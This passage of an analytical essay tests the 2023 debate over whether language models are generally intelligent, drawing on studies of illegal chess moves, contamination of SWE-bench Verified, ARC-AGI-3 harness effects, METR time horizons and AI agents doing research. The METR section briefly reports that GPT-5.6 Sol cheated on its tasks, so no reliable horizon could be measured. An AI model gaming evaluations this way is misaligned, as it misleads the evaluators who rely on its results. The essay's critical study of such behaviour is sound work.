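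Playing legal chess doesn't require playing well. For example, in a joke opening called the Bongcloud, White brings the king out on the second move, which is legal but very bad.

### The model that kept to the rules

On 18 September 2023, a few weeks before the Noema essay, OpenAI released a model called GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GrantSlatton (2023), who had tried to build a chess player from GPT-4, posted results the same day. Even when given descriptions of the board and told to reason in steps, GPT-4 had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead. The new model beat Stockfish at a setting rated about 1,700 and never attempted an illegal move. This rating is on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%.

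Four days later, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini reported much the same in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). GPT-4 couldn't get through a full game against him without a few illegal moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, though he is a casual player. He connected it to the chess site Lichess, where it played at least a few thousand moves without making an illegal one.

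Another programmer, whose post appears in GrantSlatton's thread, had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of its 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal and about 24 were illegal, so at most about 13% of the 180 games contained an illegal move.

The two results don't quite agree. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of 3,000 legal moves in a row would be about one in 8,000. The games or the prompts may have differed, or the programs may have turned the model's text into moves differently. Carlini describes one such problem. In chess notation, castling is O-O on the king's side and O-O-O on the queen's side. After an opponent castled on the king's side, the prompt ended in "O-O", and the model continued it with "-O", in effect changing the opponent's move. Carlini fixed this by adding a space, but a program without that fix might have recorded an illegal move.

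In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher (2023) ran hundreds of games with several versions of GPT, different prompts and different engines. He estimated GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1,750 Elo and found that it could play legal moves throughout a game.

So Marcus and Davis were right about GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, but a model that mostly followed the rules had been available for weeks before they wrote. Whether it was reliable depends on the standard. An error in 0.3% of moves is impressive for a program that was never given the rules as code, but it meant that the model tried an illegal move in one game out of eight, which a chess club would not tolerate for long from a member.

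### Why a weaker model played better

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was not a better model than GPT-4 in general. OpenAI describes its capabilities as similar to those of "GPT-3 era models", according to Willison (2024). The difference in their chess came largely from how people used them. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, whereas GPT-4 was available as a chat model, which answers messages.

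There are two common ways to write down chess as text. A game record lists the moves in order, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". A FEN string describes a single position instead. The string for the start of a game is:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

It lists the eight rows from Black's side to White's, with small letters for black pieces, capitals for white ones and digits for runs of empty squares. It then gives the side to move, the remaining castling rights, any pawn that can be captured by the special *en passant* rule, and two counters.

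Carlini gave the completion model a game record and had it predict how the record would continue. The header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2,900 and 2,800, though he thought these details made little difference. Most games posted online are fairly good, so the most likely next move is usually a good one. When Carlini opened with the Bongcloud, a terrible early king move played as a joke, the model replied with the same move, presumably because people who meet this opening online tend to join in the joke.

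A chat model receives the same moves formatted as a conversation, and few chess games in its training text would have looked like that. In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish's lowest setting, and all but the old completion model did badly. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the completion model could challenge Stockfish on its lower settings. Dynomight then tried to improve the play of GPT-4o, a chat model, by changing the prompt. According to Willison, adding three examples of a game with a legal reply helped enormously, and with further changes GPT-4o played almost as well as the completion model.

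This is good evidence that the ability was there and that the chat format hid it. GPT-4 probably didn't fail because its training data lacked chess, since OpenAI's researchers later said that the data had included games by players rated above 1,800. Tuning for chat doesn't destroy the ability. An ordinary ChatGPT model that received the whole list of moves each time reached a rating of 1,402 over 19 games on Chess.com, and almost all its moves were legal. Dynomight found a much smaller gap between chat models and the untuned versions in other companies' model families, so the effect may be partly due to how OpenAI trained its models.

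One person in GrantSlatton's thread suggested that OpenAI might have trained the new model to pass a chess test, which someone had added to the company's public collection of tests six months earlier. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for this. Training on chess would explain the model's skill, but it wouldn't mean that the model was only repeating games from its training data. Carlini played a few dozen games that reached positions nobody had posted online, and the model still played well.

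The effect of the prompt complicates the argument for both sides of the AGI dispute. If a critic asks a chatbot for a move and gets an illegal one, that tests only one prompt, and a better prompt may produce a legal game. But Marcus can fairly reply that a person who knows the rules doesn't need the question presented as a game between Kasparov and Carlsen.

### When the model can ask for the legal moves

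Two years later, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models in a setup meant to make the rules as easy to follow as possible. On each turn, the model can look at the board, ask for a list of all legal moves, or make a move. It doesn't see the earlier moves. It loses if it goes ten rounds of conversation without making a move, or if it fails three times within one round to give a valid action or move.

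The first opponent was a program that picked its moves at random from the legal ones. Each model played 30 games as Black. For each group or model, the table gives the percentage of games that ended in each way:

| | Lost through instruction failures | Lost by checkmate | Drawn | Won by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 45.4% |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
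| o3 (medium effort) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| o3 (low effort) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.0% | 6.7% | 90.0% | 3.3% |

The models without reasoning lost nearly three quarters of their games, almost always without being checkmated. These averages exclude more than ten models that scored nothing. GPT-4o played legally but poorly. In 30 games against a player that chose moves at random, it had no instruction failures but won only once. Most of those games ran nearly to the limit of 100 moves a side.

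The 71.9% includes every kind of instruction failure, so it is not the rate of illegal moves. A model fails if it makes an illegal move, such as moving a rook through a pawn. It also fails if its reply names no valid action, such as "I'll take your bishop!" where the program expects a command, or if the conversation loops.

Kolasani and colleagues varied the set-up for two small reasoning models, which helps to separate these causes. They scored each model by its wins plus half its draws, as a percentage of its games:

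| Set-up | o4-mini (low effort) | Grok 3 Mini (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: three actions | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, one action | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| Three actions, board as a FEN string | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| Same, but no legal moves available | 86.7 | 36.7 |

Having to choose between actions hindered o4-mini more than losing access to the legal moves. Its score rose by 23 points when it only had to make a move, and fell by 8 when it could no longer ask for the list of legal moves. It did better with a FEN string and no list than in the standard set-up, where it could ask for the list. Grok 3 Mini gained 10 points from the simpler format and lost 27 without the list, so it seems to have depended much more on being given the legal moves. With only 30 games in each condition, a difference of a few points could be luck.

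The researchers then tested the best models against Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They estimated o3 at low effort at about 758 Elo. It scored 72% against the engine set to 750 and only 3% at 1,375. The average player on Chess.com has a rating of about 611, so o3 was a little better than the average member and very far below a master. It was also weaker than the 2023 completion model, though the ratings come from different engines and aren't strictly comparable.

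### With and without the list

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured legality more directly. It gave a range of systems 1,000 positions from real games between models and counted how often the chosen move was legal. In the first two conditions, the model saw the position as a FEN string, either with or without a list of the legal moves. In the third, blindfold condition, it saw only the moves so far, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns, and had to reconstruct the board.

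| Model | Board and list | Board, no list | Blindfold, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.8% | 64.2% | 75.3% |

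When the prompt listed the legal moves, nearly all the models could pick one nearly all the time. Without the list, the three non-reasoning models failed on about three positions in ten. Even o3, which chose a legal move 98.0% of the time, would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt in only about 45% of games, because the chance of an error accumulates with each step, as it does in biographies.

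In the blindfold test, three of the reasoning models did much worse and o3 did somewhat worse. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B made more legal moves from the conversation than from an exact description of the board, which fits with the old completion model's success on game records. Liu and colleagues read some of the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board move by move and had trouble in long games, especially beyond 90 turns. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly guessed a continuation from the last move, which produced a legal move about three times in four, but often a poor one.

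In full games, Liu and colleagues also recorded replies from which their program could not extract a move. These are format errors, and if we set them aside, the results look quite different. Let $I$ be the share of all attempts that were illegal moves and $L$ the share that were legal. Among the replies that contained a readable move, the illegal share is

$$\frac{I}{I+L}$$

For o3 without a list, 51.1% of attempts were format errors, 1.6% were illegal and 47.3% were legal. The illegal share of readable moves is then 1.6 / 48.9, or 3.3%. The same calculation gives these figures for the others:

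| Model | Format errors, no list | Readable moves that were illegal, no list | Readable moves that were illegal, with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51.1% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 16.9% | 10.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 41.4% | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 made a higher share of legal moves (57.8%) than o3 (47.3%), but o3 failed to write its move in the right format half the time, which is strange for such a capable model. With format errors excluded, o3 was by far the best at following the rules and DeepSeek-V3 the worst. Liu and colleagues report that the reasoning models often corrected the format on a later try. Some answers may have hit the 16,384-token limit before reaching a move.

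The shares of illegal moves are probably a little too high, because a model that failed had to try again in the same position, so hard positions counted more than once. A model that kept failing after five retries forfeited the game. Forfeits ended 31% of games in the arena and checkmate only 25%, although most of the models were given the list of legal moves.

Liu and colleagues found that training on chess made a small model, Qwen3-8B, much better at finding legal moves. Before the training, it found one in just 9.8% of the positions without the list. Training it on discussions of chess and on good answers by larger models raised the figure to 66.3%. Practice on 56,000 positions, with rewards for the right format, legal moves and strong moves, then raised it to 87.6%, which is better than GPT-4.1, a much more expensive model to build. This suggests that illegal moves are not a fixed limit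 of language models, but a critic could reply that a system that needs special training for each game is what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called narrow.

### Is there a board inside the model?

Hackaday wrote that a language model has "no concept of board state", but Carlini concluded from his games that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct must keep a world model of the board in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the text. To make a legal move from a record of 40 moves, the network has to track which pieces have moved and which have been captured.

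Researchers can look for such a record with a probe, a small program trained to work out what stands on each square. Its only input is the network's activations after the network has processed part of a game. If the probe succeeds on games that weren't in its training data, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations so that the probe's output matches a different board, and see whether the network's predicted moves change to fit.

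Carlini had long doubted that language models could have world models, but he partly changed his mind after a probing study found that a model trained on Othello moves can learn to represent the board internally. He adds that Othello is much simpler than chess, since its pieces don't move. Training on nothing but Othello also strongly favors learning the board, whereas any one game makes up little of the training of a general model like ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so outsiders can't probe it and have to rely on how it plays.

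Carlini tested this with several thousand chess puzzles from Lichess. He found the games they came from and asked the model to continue each one, counting a puzzle as solved if the model found every move of the solution. He then used a program to construct a different game that reached the same position through legal but absurd moves, such as giving away a queen. A chess engine's choice of move doesn't depend on how the position arose, but the language model solved only half as many puzzles after the absurd games.

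Carlini offers two explanations. The strange moves may have disrupted the model's internal board, or the model may have inferred that the players were weak and predicted a weak player's next move. The second explanation would not mean that the model had lost track of the position. Counting illegal moves would help to decide between them, because a model that is only imitating a beginner should still mostly follow the rules, but his puzzle score treats illegal moves and legal wrong moves alike. A player in GrantSlatton's thread tried something similar by hand, making awkward moves and giving away pieces to create chaos. The model made no illegal moves in that game, though it had made one in an ordinary game just before. This slightly favours Carlini's second explanation, but it is only one game.

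Models still make illegal moves when they receive the position as a FEN string and don't have to remember anything. Liu and colleagues tested how well models read such a string by naming a square, in 200 cases, and asking which piece stood there and where it could legally go. GPT-4.1 named the right piece 98% of the time. Of the moves it listed, 89% were legal, and it listed 92% of the legal moves. Its errors were therefore mostly about where pieces could move, not where they stood. DeepSeek-R1 got every piece right, and 99% of the moves it listed were legal. Yet it chose an illegal move in more than one position in six when it had to consider the whole board. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors add up when a model must check every piece.

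Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a more basic failure on unusual-looking boards. They asked six models to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, and then the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Only pawns are restricted to one direction, so rotating a board without them doesn't change the position's value, castling rights aside. But it does change the FEN string, where White's king now usually appears near the beginning, where Black's king is in most real games.

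All six models failed, giving similar scores to at most one pair in ten. They also declined to evaluate 1,367 of the turned positions, compared with 355 of the originals, and in nearly all of these refusals they called a legal position illegal. In 818 cases they claimed that one side had more than one king, which means they had misread the string before applying any rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1 in a position with only one.

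The same researchers gave the models 500 positions that really were illegal, such as ones with two white kings or a white pawn on the first row. They told the models to check each position and decline to score it if it broke the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 96.0% of the time, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2%, Kimi K2 Turbo 74.0% and Grok 4.1 Fast 55.6%. Kimi's rate would have been about 81% without failed connections. DeepSeek Chat scored more than half of the illegal positions.

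Some of the violations were obscure, such as a castling right that the king's position ruled out, and many people would miss those. A high refusal rate is also less impressive from models that report second kings that aren't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the six models that used reasoning, did best here. Hu and colleagues warn that this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the models differ in many other ways, and a company filter could also have rejected some positions.

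The results fit neither a complete internal board nor mere word association very well. A model could not play thousands of legal moves in new games without some grasp of the position, but if that grasp were complete, its performance would not depend so heavily on whether the white king is at the top or the bottom of a string. Good performance on ordinary positions is therefore a poor guide to performance on unusual ones.

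### How often do people make illegal moves?

*ChessBench* (2026), a short text credited to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, says that competent human players virtually never make illegal moves. This is surely close to the truth for over-the-board play, but the text gives no figure, and a good one would be hard to obtain. Chess sites block illegal moves, so their records of millions of games contain none. Tournament rules set penalties for illegal moves, which suggests that they do happen.

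Maia-1100, the program that Liu and colleagues used to represent an average human player, made no illegal moves. But it is a specialised chess engine trained to choose moves as people do, so its record doesn't show how often people forget a pin. The researchers used it to measure the models' playing strength, and none of the models, including o3, won a game against it.

A fair comparison with people would also have to match the conditions. A model that sees only a list of moves is playing blindfold, and most casual players would lose track of the pieces long before move 40 if they tried that. By that standard, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better than an ordinary person at keeping to the rules. A FEN string gives a model the full position, but in a form that most people would first have to copy onto a board. Reasoning models can do the same by writing the board out, and they have thousands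 of tokens in which to check a move. It therefore seems fair to compare their illegal moves with those of a careful beginner at a real board, who would probably make fewer.

### Where the objection still holds

Marcus and Davis's complaint was not true of all language models even when they wrote it, but it was true of ordinary chat models that choose moves for themselves, and it was still true of them in 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all made illegal moves far too often to finish a normal game without help. Reasoning greatly reduced the problem for the best model, o3, and reduced it less for the others. Giving the models a list of legal moves nearly eliminated the problem, but then they no longer had to work out which moves were legal, which is the ability the objection is about.

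The newest models are harder to judge. The tests by Kolasani, Liu and Hu and their colleagues cover systems from 2025 or earlier, so they leave out GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of autumn 2026. Those models may do better, since an equally basic failure, in multiplication, disappeared from the best models within three years. But *ChessBench*, from July 2026, suggests that the problem persists. It reports that a version of Claude Opus chose a legal move only 8% of the time by itself and 73% when given a list, and it rates the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 1,149 Elo.

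The 8% is hard to believe as a measure of chess knowledge, since the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68% in Liu and colleagues' test. The 73% adds to the doubt, because a model that can't copy a move from a list in more than a quarter of cases is probably having trouble with the format or the instructions, which would lower the 8% too. *ChessBench* concludes that the models fail to maintain an adequate picture of the board, but the list would also improve results if the picture were fine and the models only failed to work out the legal moves from it.

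The set-up also matters because the 2023 claim allows the models to use tools. A model that can write and run code could use a standard chess library to check each move before playing it. Its moves would then be legal as long as it copied them correctly. None of these experiments allowed this. They tested what a model can do in its own text, and a chatbot with such tools might make far fewer illegal moves.

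## New tasks and whole pieces of work

The models' training text is full of biographies and chess. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the models general because they could also take on tasks that their developers had never trained them for. Testing that requires tasks that are new to the model, which have become difficult to find. A fair test should also include work that takes a person hours or days.

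### What 80% on a coding test meant

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of real programming for about a year and a half. Its 500 problems are bug reports and requests that programmers resolved in 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes only if the new code passes all of a set of tests that the model can't see.

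OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. Most often, the tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One set of tests looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for work beyond what was described. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

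That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. If the problems outside the audit are sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, so the best models were already near that limit.

But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies, with up to 15 turns for each problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

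So the scores were too low for one reason and too high for another, and the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. The 31 problems, 6% of the test, are only a rough guide to how much seeing the answers raised GPT-5.2's score, because it may have guessed a few of them and could also have had help from solutions it had seen to the fair problems. The audit partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who accuse developers of training on the benchmarks. It shows that the models had seen the answers, but not that anyone intended this, since the problems come from public code that many developers train on anyway.

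The 2023 claim covers programming, but the test's scores are poor evidence for either side because they reflect memorization and faulty marking as well as skill. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken.

### Games without instructions

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with something new. In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on these puzzles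 in March 2026. All the models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing about were of that kind.

Reasoning models did much better, but even secret puzzles may become familiar to them. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and in its reasoning it referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The foundation believes developers had trained their models on very many similar puzzles, whether they meant to or not.

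The third version, ARC-AGI-3, therefore consists of small video games whose players aren't told what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the grid changes only after an action. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A model receives the grid as text and is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action.

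ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games describes the testers as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

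$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the median number among the people who completed that level. A cap stops one very fast level from distorting the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25% for the level. If it takes more than five times as many, the testers end the attempt. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

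When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get about the same score if it completed only the first level of one game in every 13, as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize wrote that month that machines able to adapt very efficiently were "still well outside our reach". In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, on a set of 55 games that the foundation keeps private.

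### Two scores for one model

Astra's better-known score of 99.9% came from playing through different software. A language model retains nothing between requests, so a program called a harness has to send it the information it needs each time. ARC Prize's standard harness sends back the model's earlier replies, including any notes for later turns, but not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI found that this harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A model playing a long game therefore had to redo much of its reasoning on every turn, and eventually the harness stopped sending it the first moves.

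The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the hidden reasoning and, when the history grows too long, replaces it with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI had already tried these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

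| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with the most reasoning in the standard one. With reasoning switched off (the bottom row), there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, yet OpenAI's harness still raised the score by more than 60 points, so the summaries probably account for much of that gain. On the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, probably because without hidden reasoning it had to do its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness keeps.

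Both figures measure the model together with its harness, because no model can play without one. The 62.7% partly measures how well Astra writes notes that it will later have to read with no other memory. It is the right figure for comparing Astra with Opus 4.6, which played the same way. The 99.9% shows what the model can do with a memory system designed for long conversations in general. It is the better figure for judging whether a machine can do the task, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT.

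A harness can also contain the strategy itself, and then the score reflects the designers' skill more than the model's. A team at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. The Provider Adapter contains no advice about games, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Hendrycks and colleagues might still call the summaries a contortion, because they compensate for memory the model lacks.

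With OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who finished them. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The games fall outside the 2023 claim, which covers only tasks that people can pose in natural language, because nobody poses the task to the models. So neither the models' near-zero scores in March nor Astra's score shows whether Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right about the models of 2023. But learning a game without being told the rules seems harder than following a description of a word game, so Astra's result is the best evidence so far for their idea that one system can take on tasks nobody prepared it for. The main doubt is that a developer may have trained a model on thousands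 of other small games. ARC Prize can't rule this out, although it made it hard to train specifically for the private games by giving them different mechanics from the public ones.

### How long a task can get

People finish most of these games within minutes. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task can get before models start to fail. Its 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and timed their attempts.

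METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, and the model usually finishes much faster. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took both figures from METR's data file on 6 October 2026.

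Both numbers come from a single curve, which METR fits to the model's results on the whole suite:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

- $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task.
- $t$ is the time the task takes a person.
- $h$ is the 50% horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is 1, so $p$ is 50%.
- $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

At 80% success the left side is 4, so the task has to be shorter than $h$ by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$. The two horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a $\beta$ of about 0.59 and a factor of about 10. The same curve gives its chances at other lengths:

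| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. Doubling the length of a task lowers the chance of success only a little, so a task must be much shorter for the chance to rise from 50% to 80%. If $\beta$ were twice as large, a model with the same 12-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and 45 minutes.

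Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail at tasks that take a person a minute or two, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere. In an analysis from March, METR (2026) counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon rose from 70 minutes to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The small number of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's 95% range runs from about 5 to 61 hours for the original 50% horizon, and from 27 minutes to nearly three hours for the original 80% horizon.

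An agent with a 50% success rate can still get the same result every time on many individual tasks. METR tested a GPT-5 agent on tasks close to its horizon. The agent succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show unreliability in the strict sense. The tasks it always fails are beyond its abilities, and a user could learn to avoid them.

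METR's tasks meet the conditions of the 2023 claim, since they come with written instructions and a program can mark the result. The 50% horizon favours Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because it rose from about four minutes for the best models in early 2024, by Metavert's figure, to a long working day two years later. Marcus and Davis have the better case at the 80% horizon. In a January post, METR (2026) warns against handing a model every task below its 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 reaches 98% only on tasks of about a minute, though METR has too few tasks to measure such high rates properly.

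The results also apply mainly to software. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models misread what was on it.

The suite has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. METR could not produce a dependable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR's file has no horizon for Astra.

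### Paid work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, which rarely come with a program that can check whether the work is good. GDPval, a test that OpenAI uses, is closer to ordinary work. Experts in each field write its tasks privately, so the answers are less likely to appear in training data, and trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. This avoids both faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but it costs much more and depends on the reviewers' taste.

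The 2023 claim covers written assignments of this kind if a reviewer's grade counts as "quantifiable performance". They are a good test of the claim's strictest reading, which requires a model to match skilled people, because they compare the model with someone who does the job for a living. A model that usually won such comparisons would support Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Marcus and Davis could still ask what happened in the other comparisons, since a client may lose more from one bad contract than she gains from several good ones.

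Price isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. SWE-Lancer tests models on freelance programming jobs, each with the fee that a client paid. According to METR, OpenAI found that models didn't fail more often at the expensive jobs, which presumably take longer. The METR researcher who mentions this says he still doesn't know why. The finding suggests that a horizon measured on one set of tasks may not carry over to another, even within programming.

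### Six days on a research question

The hardest pieces of work are those where nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agent had six days to answer each question and write a paper.

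The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. For each question it had $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing, and access to the open web and several AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's two papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired failing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only for things like dealing with a bug in the harness, extending a deadline and asking for clearer prose. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own.

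The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no solution of this type existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never started again. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

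Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. This agent had the opposite problem with money, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, but it too ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. The researchers saw no sign that the Opus agents had faked or hidden results.

Research is a borderline case for the 2023 claim. The question and the answer are both in words, and people do research, but very few could do this research. A grade from 1 to 6 is a rough measurement, and when NeurIPS once had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The engineering supports Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, because the agents competently did a long series of varied tasks. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also expected that models would soon be able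 to plan and carry out a whole operation, and in these two cases, nearly three years later, the planning failed. That is closer to the prediction of Marcus and Davis, who had named planning as a weak point.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own answers for comparison. Some of the lead researchers say openly that they doubt AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. The agents used models from before Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with stronger ones. The most important thing missing is a human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers, and nobody gave a competent outside researcher the same question, the same budget and six days.
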